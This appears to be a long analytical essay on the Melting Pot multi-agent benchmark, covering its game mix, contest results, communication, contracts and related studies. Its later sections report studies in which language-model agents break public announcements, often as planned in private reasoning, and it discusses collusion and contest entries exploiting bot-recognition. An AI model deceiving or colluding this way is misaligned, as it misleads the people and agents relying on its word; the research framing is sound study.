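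Melting Pot's three scenarios test less detective work than these rules allow. In two of them, focal crewmates face an impostor that attacks at the first opportunity and takes little care to avoid witnesses. In the third, a focal impostor faces crewmates that are poor at detecting impostors but run away when it chases them. So focal crewmates never face an impostor that patiently acts like a crewmate, and a focal impostor can succeed without being very convincing.

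### Power to remove, but not to rule

The unequal roles give some players power over others, but no player in these games has lasting authority over another's choices or rewards. The parent in *Daycare* can refuse to fetch fruit, but it can't forbid the child to eat from the shrubs. The child's tantrum stops the parent's rewards for only 100 steps, and the child can't eat during that time either.

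In *Predator-Prey*, an eaten player returns after 200 steps and can move freely. The impostor in *Hidden Agenda* can remove a crewmate for the rest of the episode but can't make the crewmate work for it. The crew can vote a player out, but they can't assign it a job or reduce its reward while it remains in play. An employer, by contrast, can give staff instructions and decide their pay for as long as they stay.

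## How evenly the games cover social situations

Almost a third of Melting Pot's 49 games are matrix games, while only one is about trade and only one involves voting. The table below groups the games by the kind of situation they create. The scenario numbers are counts of the scenarios that Agapiou and colleagues describe.

| Situation | Games | Number of games | Scenarios | Players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
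| Two-person dilemmas and coordination | Matrix games, *Coins* | 16 | Over 114 | 2 or 8 |
| Joint work | *Collaborative Cooking*, *Chemistry*, *Boat Race*, *Coop Mining* | 13 | 46 | 2 to 9 |
| Unequal or hidden roles | *Predator-Prey*, *Daycare*, *Hidden Agenda* | 6 | 29 | 2 to 13 |
| Claiming and fighting over space | *Territory*, *Paintball* | 5 | 20 | 5 to 9 |
| Preserving a shared resource | *Commons Harvest*, *Factory of the Commons* | 4 | 15 | 3 or 7 |
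| Paying for a public good | *Clean Up*, *Allelopathic Harvest*, *Externality Mushrooms* | 3 | 16 | 5 to 16 |
| Trade and gifts | *Fruit Market*, *Gift Refinements* | 2 | 11 | 6 to 16 |

The matrix games and *Coins* make up a third of the games but over 45% of the scenarios. The two-player *Prisoner's Dilemma* alone has ten scenarios, compared with four for *Fruit Market*. One likely reason is that scenarios for the matrix games and *Coins* took little work to make. Once the designers had bots that could collect each kind of token, they needed only a short script to create a new partner, such as one that retaliates after a third defection.

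This imbalance affects any average over the suite. If an agent scored 1 in every matrix game and every kitchen and 0 everywhere else, its average over the 49 games would be 0.45. It would be 0.11 if each of the 18 families and stand-alone games counted equally. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking of agents depends on how each scenario is weighted. In the 2023 public contest, the top two teams did very well in some of the four games and very badly in others. *Melting Pot Contest* concludes that ranking the teams on each game separately would have prevented this.

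Eleven games have no variant with another map or another number of players. Some of them closely resemble other games in the suite, since *Coins* is a prisoner's dilemma and *Coop Mining* is a stag hunt. But no other game can substitute for *Fruit Market*, *Daycare* or *Hidden Agenda*. An agent that does badly in *Fruit Market* may be unable to bargain, or it may not have learned how offers work on that map. A second trading game would help researchers tell which.

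Researchers don't always learn more from adding games of the same kind, though. The tested agents never managed to make soup, so researchers found out little more from seven cooking games than they would have from one.

### Small groups and short relationships

Fifteen of the games have two players, 28 have three to nine, and only six have more, up to sixteen. In 22 games, including the eight-player matrix games, each reward depends directly on just two players. The other six players in those matrix games matter mainly as alternative partners and as competitors for tokens.

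Physical force is common in the games. In at least 11 of them, some or all players can freeze or remove others with a beam, and in the four *Predator-Prey* games, predators remove other players by eating them. So agents in these games can deal with a difficult co-player by getting rid of it, as agents did in the early commons experiments.

The players also don't know one another for long. An episode lasts 2,000 steps in *Allelopathic Harvest*, 2,400 in *Boat Race* and at most 3,000 in *Hidden Agenda*. Agents can use what they saw earlier in an episode, but they can't keep learning across test episodes.

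The agents in the 2022 tests were also impatient, because Agapiou and colleagues trained them to value a reward 1% less for each step they had to wait for it. A reward 100 steps away was worth 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away less than 1%. Such an agent has almost no reason to behave well now for a partnership that brings rewards 500 steps later. Other researchers could train more patient agents, since the games don't set this discount.

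### Large populations and identical copies

A habit that is harmless in one agent can be disastrous when many agents share it. *Melting Pot Contest* gives the example of overusing a shared resource, which a large group can survive if only one member does it. Scenarios with different numbers of focal players partly test this effect, but none has more than sixteen players.

Much larger populations would also weaken retaliation. A player who picks partners at random in an eight-player matrix game has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the same partner in its next encounter. Among 1,000 players, the chance would be one in 999. A cheat would rarely meet its victims again, so cooperation would depend much more on enforced rules or on players learning about strangers from others, and the existing games leave little room for either.

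Identical copies of one agent already appear in the tests. Agapiou and colleagues trained seven agents for *Clean Up* in each run, then filled each focal place by drawing one of them at random, so the same agent could be drawn more than once. In a scenario with four focal players, the chance that at least two are copies is

1 − (7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/7⁴ ≈ 65%

Copies that always made the same choice would have an advantage in the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, because they would always earn more by cooperating than by defecting. They would do badly in *Clean Up*, where they would all either abandon the orchard or leave the river dirty. To divide the work, they would need some difference between them, such as their positions on the map.

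Several contest teams found a way for their agents to divide the work. The winning entry was a set of hand-written programs. In *Clean Up*, copies of the program walked to the west wall and stood side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others at the wall became harvesters. Another team's agents lined up in the river and divided the work according to how many of them had arrived.

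The winning programs also used a recognition signal. At the start of *Territory: Rooms*, each copy turned and painted in a fixed sequence, and if a neighbour did not do the same, the copy treated it as an outsider. A third team wanted its agents to turn blue in *Allelopathic Harvest* so that they could recognise one another, but it mixed up the numbers for red and blue and did poorly in that game.

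The organisers had not expected hand-written programs to exploit the difference between focal players and bots. These tactics help explain how an entry can score well in a test of getting along with strangers by recognising copies of itself and coordinating with them. The scenarios don't separate the ability to get along with strangers from the ability to coordinate with copies, because they don't systematically vary how many of the focal players are copies. The 2021 universalisation test, which used only copies, came closest to separating them.

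### The designers' table of concepts

Leibo and colleagues summarised the original 21 games in a table with 22 properties. Some describe a game's structure, such as whether the players have the same roles, whether they can undo damage, and how many players affect one another's rewards. Others describe behaviour that may arise, including reciprocity, deception, respect for property, fair sharing, following conventions, dividing up tasks, trust, free riding and stubbornness. Stubbornness matters in *Bach or Stravinsky* because a player who refuses to give up its favourite composer may get its way.

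Leibo and colleagues also distinguish games in which the players' interests mostly conflict from games in which they mostly correspond. They put 12 games in the conflicting group, including *Clean Up* and the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and 9 in the corresponding group, including *Stag Hunt* and *Chemistry*. If the 2022 versions of these families keep the same labels, the counts rise to 16 and 20, so most of the added games are ones in which the players' interests mostly correspond. The new kitchens and two-player matrix games account for most of the increase.

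Leibo and colleagues warn that the table is a rough guide and not "a serious theoretical attempt to classify multi-agent situations". Agapiou and colleagues repeat the warning for their own version of the table. The warning is fair because a concept can be relevant to a game without affecting the score. For instance, *Territory* players can divide the walls fairly, but the main score doesn't measure how evenly they do so.

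*Melting Pot Contest* similarly lists behaviours that might emerge in the contest's four games. For the eight-player *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the list includes reciprocity, deception, teaching, sanctioning and coalition formation. The winning entry's program for that game used none of these. It preferred "defect" tokens, took "cooperate" tokens if no others were in view, and approached the nearest available player. The entry did poorly in this game but won the contest on its average score.

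The contest's organisers also used 16 tags to label what the scenarios demand of an agent. *Melting Pot Contest* names four of them: resident mode, visitor mode, defence and flexibility. The organisers used the tags and the identity of the game to predict how eight of the teams would score in each of the 51 final scenarios. For all eight, their most accurate statistical model made smaller errors than a prediction based on the team's average score.

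A second model, less accurate but easier to interpret, gave each team a profile of abilities. It rated the winning entry highly for defence and flexibility but lowest of the eight for the *Prisoner's Dilemma*. A team that was weak in most respects did best in *Allelopathic Harvest*.

Such profiles are more informative than a single average, but they don't show that the tags measure general abilities. Two of the four named tags only record whether focal players are the majority. Both models also used the game's identity to make their predictions, and the organisers tested them only on the same four games. It is unclear whether a team that is flexible in *Clean Up* would also be flexible in, say, *Fruit Market*.

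### Other lists of what social life demands

The designers chose the rows of their own table, so a list written for another purpose is a fairer test of coverage. In their introduction, Agapiou and colleagues list the abilities that help people cooperate. The table in this section compares these abilities with the closest matches in the games.

| Human abilities | Closest match in the suite | What the games lack |
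|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and negotiation | Offers in *Fruit Market*, borders in *Territory* | Arguments and explanations |
| Reciprocity and concern for reputation | Tit-for-tat bots, conditional cleaners in *Clean Up* | A reputation that outlasts the episode |
| Alliances and aligning incentives | Guarding apples in pairs in *Commons Harvest: Partnership* | Agreements to defend one another |
| Imitation and teaching | Adopting a group's convention, punishing a bot until it cooperates | Showing a newcomer how to do something |
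| Leadership and responsibility | Cleaning first so that others join in | Giving someone a task and holding them to it |
| Commitments and promises | Visibly collecting one kind of token | Promises |
| Trust and monitoring | Giving first in *Gift Refinements*, watching other boats in *Boat Race* | Records of past conduct |
| Sharing and division of labour | *Collaborative Cooking*, *Chemistry* | Agreeing in advance on who does what |
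| Norms and institutions | Conventions, voting in *Hidden Agenda* | Making or changing a rule |

Reciprocity, trust and division of labour are covered best, with many scenarios designed around them. Leadership has the weakest coverage, since a player can at most set an example. Alliances are also difficult to form. Agapiou and colleagues note that players in the eight-player *Running with Scissors* could form them in principle, but have no apparent way to collude.

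In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and colleagues, including Leibo, propose a shorter list of four capabilities that agents need for cooperation: understanding others, communicating, making credible commitments, and building or using institutions. Melting Pot mostly tests understanding others. An agent has to work out from a bot's behaviour whether the bot is a free rider, a tit-for-tat player or a cook who never moves. Only a few games involve the other three capabilities.

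More of these capabilities would not always be better. *Melting Pot Contest* points out that an agent that can credibly commit to a peaceful agreement might use the same ability for coercion. A game with commitments would therefore need scenarios for both uses.

Interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology, describes situations by how people affect one another rather than by the skills they need. In *An Atlas of Interpersonal Situations* (2003), Harold Kelley and colleagues use six dimensions:

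- **Degree of dependence.** How much do a person's outcomes depend on someone else? A cook in the *Forced* kitchen can't serve any soup alone, while the owner of a closed room in *Commons Harvest* needs nobody.
- **Mutuality.** Do both sides depend on each other equally? Players have different roles or tastes in only ten of the 49 games.
- **Basis of dependence.** Does one person directly control what the other gets, or does the result depend on how their choices combine? In *Coins*, a player lowers its partner's reward by taking the wrong coin. In *Pure Coordination*, none of the three colours earns a player anything unless its partner chooses the same one.
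- **Shared or opposed interests.** The suite covers the whole range, from *Running with Scissors* to *Collaborative Cooking*.
- **Timing.** Do people act at once or in turn, and does one choice open up others later? Melting Pot players all act at the same time on every step, although many of their choices have delayed effects.
- **Information.** What do people know about the situation and one another? Almost every game limits what players can see, but few give one side important knowledge that the other side lacks.

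Of the items on this list, Melting Pot covers the degree and basis of dependence and the mix of interests well. It covers mutuality, timing and unequal information less well, partly because it did not fully support unequal roles until version 2.0.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three ways groups of advanced AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though they could all gain from it. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, as when sellers secretly agree to keep prices high.

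Melting Pot has many games in which miscoordination or conflict can occur, but no scenario designed to detect collusion. In one *Fruit Market* scenario, the eight focal apple farmers could all hold out for more bananas per apple. If the eight banana-farming bots accepted those terms, the farmers' score would rise at the bots' expense, and this would count as an improvement on the main score.

### The omissions of 2021 and the case for a narrow suite

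Leibo and colleagues said they had left out three areas of existing research: communication and language, turn-based games, and games that involve physics. They saw no reason why later scenarios couldn't include communication. Since then, *Fruit Market* has added offers and *Hidden Agenda* has added votes, but neither includes language. The contest's rules let agents communicate only through their actions in the game.

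The lack of physics probably matters least, because controlling a simulated body is mostly a different problem from dealing with other players. The lack of turn-based games matters more. Players who take turns can wait for an offer or a threat and then answer it, but in Melting Pot, a player who waits for a co-player to finish may lose apples or territory in the meantime.

There are good reasons to keep a suite narrow, including the labour and computation each game requires. Leibo and colleagues compare designing a single test environment to making a new computer game, and they saved labour by reusing each game with many sets of bots. In the 2022 tests, each learning algorithm needed three runs of eight agents for an eight-player game, and each agent trained for a billion steps.

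Small, simple worlds keep the computing requirements manageable. The contest's organisers reduced the agents' view from 88 by 88 pixels to 11 by 11, which sped up training without significantly changing the results and helped people with little computing power take part.

A narrow suite also gives researchers more control. When two scenarios on the same map differ only in their bots, a difference in score must come from how the agents deal with those bots. If the agents also had to write persuasive messages, a low score might reflect poor language skills rather than poor judgement about a partner.

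The third advantage is comparability. Leibo and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to compare algorithms like for like, as they can in image recognition. Agapiou and colleagues left out the extra cooking rewards for the same reason.

Simple games also have a drawback. Someone who has worked out the best plan for a small game can write it into a program without building an agent that can adapt to new situations. *Melting Pot Contest* attributes the success of the hand-written programs partly to rules that people could easily understand, and suggests that more complicated rules might have favoured trained agents.

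Cost, control and comparability are better reasons for leaving out language or physics than for the uneven mix of games. A second trading game or another game with unequal roles would have worked with the same software and tests as the sixth and seventh kitchen games. Google DeepMind says on its repository page that it plans to cover more social interactions in the coming years. The contest's organisers planned their next competition for agents built on language models. They chose a different platform for it, Concordia, a software library in which agents describe their actions in words.

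## Communication between players

Melting Pot players can't send one another messages, but in some games they can learn something from what a co-player does or displays.

| Game | What other players can see | What they can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| *Daycare* | The child trying to pick a fruit | Which fruit it wants |
| *Hidden Agenda* | Votes | Whom each player suspects |
| *Fruit Market* | Posted offers | The price a farmer will accept |
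| *Allelopathic Harvest* | A player's colour | Which colour it last planted |

These signals can express far less than open messages could. A *Fruit Market* player can post only 18 different offers (one to three of either fruit for one to three of the other), and none of them means "I'll pay you back later" or "that farmer cheated me". With language, players could discuss past events, make plans, including conditional ones, and share what they know about other players.

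Most of these signals also have consequences, so it is harder to mislead other players with them. The game carries out an offer as soon as someone matches it, so a farmer can't advertise a price and then refuse to trade. A player who wants to look like a red planter has to plant red berries. The votes in *Hidden Agenda* come closest to ordinary talk, because players can change them freely until the voting ends. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that people can send without giving anything up or committing to anything.

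### What cheap talk can change

Cheap talk can help players settle on one of several equilibria, as *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. *Bach or Stravinsky* is a simple example of a game with several equilibria. If both players pick the same composer, the player who prefers that composer gets 3 and the other gets 2. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose two strangers play once without communicating, and both choose at random. The Bach fan will do this only if both choices earn the same on average. If the Stravinsky fan picks Bach with probability *q*, the Bach fan earns an average of 3*q* by picking Bach and 2(1 − *q*) by picking Stravinsky. These are equal when *q* is 0.4, and either choice then earns 1.2. By the same reasoning, the Bach fan picks Bach with probability 0.6. The players make the same choice only 48% of the time.

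Now suppose both players can see a coin toss, and pick Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. They always make the same choice, so each earns (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 on average. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because a player who picks a different composer from the other gets nothing.

Players who can send messages can simulate a coin flip. They each announce 0 or 1 at the same time, then pick Bach if the numbers match and Stravinsky if they differ. As long as one player chooses its number at random, the other can't bias the result.

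Even one exchange of proposals helps. Suppose both players name a composer at the same time, follow the proposals if they match, and otherwise choose at random as before. In equilibrium, each player proposes its own favourite about 69% of the time and earns about 1.75 on average.

Cheap talk doesn't change the outcome of a one-shot *Prisoner's Dilemma* between selfish players. Even after both promise to cooperate, each earns more by defecting: 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. A player who plans to defect also has a reason to promise cooperation, because it earns 5 instead of 1 if the promise persuades the other to cooperate. The other player therefore has no reason to believe the promise.

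In *Stag Hunt*, a promise to hunt the stag is easier to believe, because a player who plans to hunt hare gets 2 whatever its partner does and so gains nothing by lying.

Repeated encounters give players a reason to be honest even when their interests conflict, because a partner who discovers a lie can stop cooperating. Talk also influences people more than the one-shot argument implies. In the 2010 commons experiment, groups harvested much more after talking, even though their plans were not binding.

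However, in a study cited by *Words or Deeds?* (2026), observers overestimated how often people kept promises and couldn't reliably pick out the broken ones, though they could tell a promise from empty talk.

### Agents that learn their own signals

A communication channel is useful only if agents learn to send informative messages and respond to them. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), groups of five agents played the forerunners of *Clean Up* and *Commons Harvest* while exchanging symbols that had no built-in meaning. On each step, every agent sent one symbol, which the others received on the next step. The most successful agents had nine symbols to choose from in the cleaning game and seven in the harvesting game.

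When the agents learned which symbols to send only from the game's own rewards, there was almost no connection between the symbols and what listeners did next. The researchers therefore gave agents an extra reward for sending symbols that changed a listener's behaviour:

influence = sum over the listener's actions of *p*(action after this symbol) × ln[*p*(action after this symbol) / *p*(action on average)]

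The average is over the symbols the sender could have sent. Suppose a listener either walks to the orchard or stays at the river. It walks to the orchard 50% of the time on average, but 80% of the time after a particular symbol. The influence of that symbol is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the listener ignores all symbols, the influence is zero.

The researchers trained the listeners' actions only on the game's rewards, so a listener had no incentive to respond to a symbol unless that increased its reward. The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training, including for agents without symbols that received the extra reward for influencing others through their actions.

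| Agents | Cleaning game | Harvesting game |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agents without symbols | 89 | 485 |
| Symbols and a reward for influence | 166 | 951 |
| No symbols, influence calculated from the other agents' actual policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| No symbols, influence estimated by each agent itself | 392 | 588 |

The agents with symbols earned nearly twice as much as the standard agents, but they also had the extra reward, so the gain can't be credited to the channel alone. In three of the four comparisons, agents without symbols that were rewarded for influencing others through their actions did better than the agents with symbols. However, they also had the advantage of receiving information about co-players' actions even when those co-players were out of view.

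One such agent in the cleaning game moved only when it was going to get an apple, so a co-player who saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside the co-player's own view. Melting Pot agents could learn a signal like this without any change to the rules.

Jaques and colleagues also found that agents influenced more by symbols tended to earn more themselves, which suggests the symbols were informative. The correlation was 0.67 in the cleaning game and 0.34 in the harvesting game. They point out that their agents met repeatedly, so an unreliable sender would have lost its influence. Senders might be less honest in one-off encounters.

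Melting Pot tests agents with strangers, which creates another problem. If one group learns to use symbol 4 for "I'm cleaning", a bot from another group won't know what it means.

### Language models managing a commons

Language models already share a language, so they can talk to strangers without first inventing a code. *Cooperate or Collapse* used this ability to test whether talking helps agents preserve a shared resource. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately choose how much to catch, find out what everyone took, and then discuss it freely. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons.

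If the lake is full, the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, indefinitely. If they take 70 tons, the remaining 30 grow to only 60, and the sustainable catch falls to 30. The fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

The researchers tested 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs, while most never did. When the researchers removed the discussions for the four most successful models, these agents overused the resource by 22% more.

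About 54% of what the agents said was negotiation, such as seeking agreement on a limit, 45% was sharing information or proposing solutions, and 1% was making excuses or punishing someone. These figures are rough. GPT-4-turbo sorted the statements into finer categories than these, and a researcher who checked 100 statements agreed with 72% of its labels.

The discussions may have helped agents trust one another, but they may also have helped them work out how much they could safely take. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch on their own, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. When the researchers added a sentence to the agents' memory stating the most that every agent could catch without shrinking the resource, the resource lasted four months longer on average.

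In another experiment, which resembles a Melting Pot scenario, four GPT-4o agents managed the resource together for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one successful run, the newcomer took large amounts at first, but the others persuaded it to take less. Players in *Commons Harvest* can zap a newcomer, but they can't explain to it why it should take less.

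### Promises and lies

Agents discussing fishing limits can also make promises they don't keep. Researchers have studied this with simpler games, including one in which five diners split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 to the person who eats it and costs 2, while an expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8. Each diner gains 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But if one diner orders the expensive dish while the other four order the cheap one, that diner gains 6.8 and the others gain 1.8 each.

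In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in one-shot versions of this and five other games. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked it to choose an action. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. The rate was 72.9% when departing would benefit the model without harming the group, and 38.4% when the model could gain at the group's expense.

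In most cases, the models' written reasoning showed little sign that they recognised they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had written the announcements, so the models had not made the promises themselves.

Models also break announcements they write themselves. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of broken announcements across the games, for groups whose agents all used the same model.

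| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

A model that is honest in one game may therefore be dishonest in another. Where the rates were highest, more than 90% of the broken announcements matched a deviation already written in the agent's private plan. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told agents to maximise their outcome and asked separately for their action and their announcement, which suggests that the two could differ.

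Agents sometimes break their announcements without harming the group. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, earning 2.99 each on average. Agents can also announce their choices honestly without cooperating. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents, they all ordered the expensive dish throughout. At first they usually announced the cheap one, but they soon began to announce their real choice. They then rated one another as more trustworthy but still earned only 2 each.

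Talk can also make agents more consistent. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play four games for ten rounds, including the *Prisoner's Dilemma* and *Stag Hunt*. In half the pairs, both models sent a one-sentence message before each round. The models changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, both players also chose the cooperative action more often.

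Much of this improvement came from two models that, without messages, switched back and forth on more than 90% of rounds, even in a game where one option was always better. For the other two models, messages reduced switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points. Much of the average effect may therefore reflect unusual behavior in two small models, and stronger models may not behave this way.

Some apparent lies may be misunderstandings. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes one exchange in which Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while its partner cooperated. In another, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation. Both could lead a partner to expect the wrong action, but the second suggests that Claude misunderstood the options.

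### Why language is hard to add to Melting Pot

Melting Pot has no message channel, and its bots respond only to what they see on the map. If a channel were added, the bots would need to understand what agents wrote. There would be no point in writing to a bot that ignored messages, and a bot that responded only to certain words would mainly reward agents for discovering those words.

A language model could serve as a bot, but it would need written descriptions of what was happening on the map. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* describes apples, trees, other players and attacks in sentences with coordinates so that language models can play *Commons Harvest*. Free text can also be ambiguous, as *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of language-model agents, points out. If a company updated or withdrew the model behind a bot, researchers could no longer compare new scores with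 old ones.

A fixed menu of messages would be easier to add. *Clean Up* players could send "I'll clean", "your turn" or "I need two helpers", and the designers could teach every bot what these mean. This would let strangers coordinate, although they still couldn't explain themselves or suggest anything the designers hadn't thought of.

Scoring is also difficult because an agent can fail to reach an agreement through poor language skills or poor social judgement. Researchers could separate the two by testing agents on the same scenario with no messages, with a fixed menu of messages and with free text. If an agent did well with the menu but badly with free text, language would be the likely cause. Researchers could also test separately whether agents understand the scenario, as *Cooperate or Collapse* did by giving models problems about how the resource grows and how much the group could sustainably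 take.

Melting Pot's main score would also reward successful lies. If a focal player in the *Prisoner's Dilemma* promised to cooperate and then defected on a bot that believed the promise, the player would receive a payoff of 5 instead of 3. Researchers would therefore need to record whether agents kept their promises, which would require rules for interpreting what they wrote.

In a fishing game, *Social Priors* (2026) counts a promise as broken if an agent's next requested catch is higher than the last limit that agent stated. If the agent gave a range, the upper end counts as the limit. *Social Priors* also checks requests against the group's limit, which it defines as the last specific proposal that some players supported and nobody opposed.

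For their next competition, the contest's organisers chose Concordia, a Google DeepMind library that is built around language rather than a grid world with language added. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025), Concordia was inspired by tabletop role-playing games, and a game master decides what happens when agents act.

### Agents that work with text

AI agents built on language models do much of their work by reading and writing text, including when they deal with one another. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* mentions automated trading, supply-chain coordination and multi-party negotiations as areas where such agents operate. An agent's Melting Pot score can't show whether it keeps its promises in such dealings or believes strangers too readily.

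An agent can do badly by believing strangers, as *When Agents Lie* found by mixing models in the restaurant game. A single Llama agent joined four Claude agents, much like a visitor in a Melting Pot scenario. When the Claude agents announced that they would order the cheap dish, the Llama agent ordered it, but they ordered the expensive one. The Llama agent earned an average of 0.02 per round, compared with 2.62 for the Claude agents. The Llama agent did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing the others.

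Shi and colleagues caution against treating their figures as estimates of how often deployed agents deceive one another. But the experiment shows why agents that can talk also need testing with unfamiliar players, since the same Llama model had earned 2.99 when playing with copies of itself.

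## Contracts and binding commitments

A contract is an agreement whose terms someone enforces by penalizing anyone who breaks them. No Melting Pot game lets players write one. Agapiou and colleagues like to think of training as a chance for agents to form an artificial civil society with its own norms and institutions, but the players have only weak substitutes for contracts.

The simultaneous swap in *Fruit Market* protects only exchanges that both sides can complete immediately. In many other games, players can zap someone who lets them down, but they have to do the punishing themselves.

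In the matrix games, a player can partly commit to a strategy by collecting tokens. After picking up five extra "cooperate" tokens in the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, it plays "cooperate" with a weight of 6/7, and it would have to pick up five "defect" tokens to return to an even mix. But its partner can't see which tokens it holds, and the player can't make its commitment depend on what its partner does.

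### A fine for defecting

A lone defector in the *Prisoner's Dilemma* normally gets 5, and its partner gets nothing. Suppose both players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator an amount *t*. A player then receives:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | *t* |
| Player defects | 5 − *t* | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 > 5 − *t*, which means *t* > 2. Against a defector, it is better if *t* > 1. So once *t* exceeds 2, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. If *t* is 2.5, for example, a lone defector gets 2.5 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. Neither player pays if both cooperate.

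Both players have to sign the contract. If the fine applies to only one of them, the other can still get 5 instead of 3 by defecting while the signer cooperates, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Someone also has to see both moves and transfer the payment, which the software can do in a computer game.

A player may refuse to sign because it hopes to exploit its partner. Signing earns it 3, while refusing and then defecting earns it 5 if the partner cooperates anyway and 1 if the partner defects. Refusing is therefore better if the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate without a contract. An agent paired with one of Melting Pot's unconditional cooperators would earn more by not signing.

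### Contracts between learning agents

In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), learning agents make contracts of this kind in longer games. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If everyone accepts, the contract transfers reward between the agents according to the state of the game and their actions. It can also include a transfer on signing. The transfers always sum to zero, so the contract itself adds no reward. The agents remain free to take any action, so an agent can still defect and accept the penalty.

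Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, selfish agents with such contracts reach the highest possible total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one that doesn't rely on threats a player would not carry out. The other agents accept a contract only if it leaves them at least as well off as playing without one. The proposer keeps the rest of the total reward, so it gains most from a contract that maximizes that total.

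In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, mutual cooperation produces 6 in total, and the partner would get 1 without a contract. The proposer can therefore add a signing fee of 2, which gives it 5 and leaves its partner with 1.

The theorem requires that every agent sees the full state of the game and that only one agent proposes contracts. Contracts must also allow transfers large enough to deter any deviation. If rewards never exceed 1 per step and agents value a reward 1% less for each step of delay, contracts must allow transfers of up to 100. Melting Pot players see only part of the map, so the theorem doesn't cover its games.

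The researchers tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. *Cleanup* and *Harvest* are earlier relatives of *Clean Up* and *Commons Harvest*. The researchers fixed the form of each contract, and the agents chose only the rate.

| Game | Contract |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A defector pays the others up to *n*, the number of players |
| Public goods | An agent pays the others up to 1.2 for each unit it doesn't invest |
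| *Harvest* | An agent that eats an apple with few others nearby pays the others up to 10 |
| *Cleanup* | The others pay an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removes |
| *Emergency Merge* | An ambulance pays cars for staying behind it, and cars ahead of it pay the ambulance |

In the public goods game, each agent can invest up to 1 unit, and the group divides 1.2 times the total investment equally. With four agents, an investor gets back 0.3 of each unit and loses 0.7, so a charge of more than 0.7 per unit withheld makes investing everything worthwhile. With eight agents, the charge has to exceed 0.85.

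Christoffersen and colleagues compared these agents with selfish agents that had no contracts, agents that could give away reward at every step, and a single controller that chose everyone's actions to maximise total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward in groups of every size, while the selfish agents and the gift-givers settled on the poor equilibrium.

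In larger groups playing *Cleanup*, standard training with contracts did less well, perhaps because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned to play under them. The researchers therefore trained agents first to play under randomly drawn contracts, then to propose and accept them. Agents trained this way did at least as well as the single controller in *Cleanup*, and often better. The controller has to learn about combinations of actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents. In *Harvest* with two agents, selfish agents without contracts did best, because the map was large enough for them to keep out of each other's way.

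The experiments show that agents can learn to use a suitable contract, but not that they can devise one. The researchers had already decided that agents should pay for waste removal or for eating scarce apples. They also gave the agents simplified information, such as the position of the nearest piece of waste, instead of an image.

### Paying without a contract

With a gift, unlike a contract, the giver decides at the time whether to give. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that gifts can't change a game's equilibria. A selfish orchard player may want someone to clean the river, but once the river is clean, the player gains nothing by paying the cleaner.

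Gifts can still help agents settle on the better of two existing equilibria. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) found this in risky coordination games, which include the stag hunt.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) describes an agent that learns which actions to reward. It chooses a reward for each co-player based on what that co-player does, taking into account both what it gives up and how the reward will change what the co-player learns. This method relies on co-players that are still learning. Melting Pot's bots have finished training, so a reward would affect them only if the designers had already trained them to respond to one.

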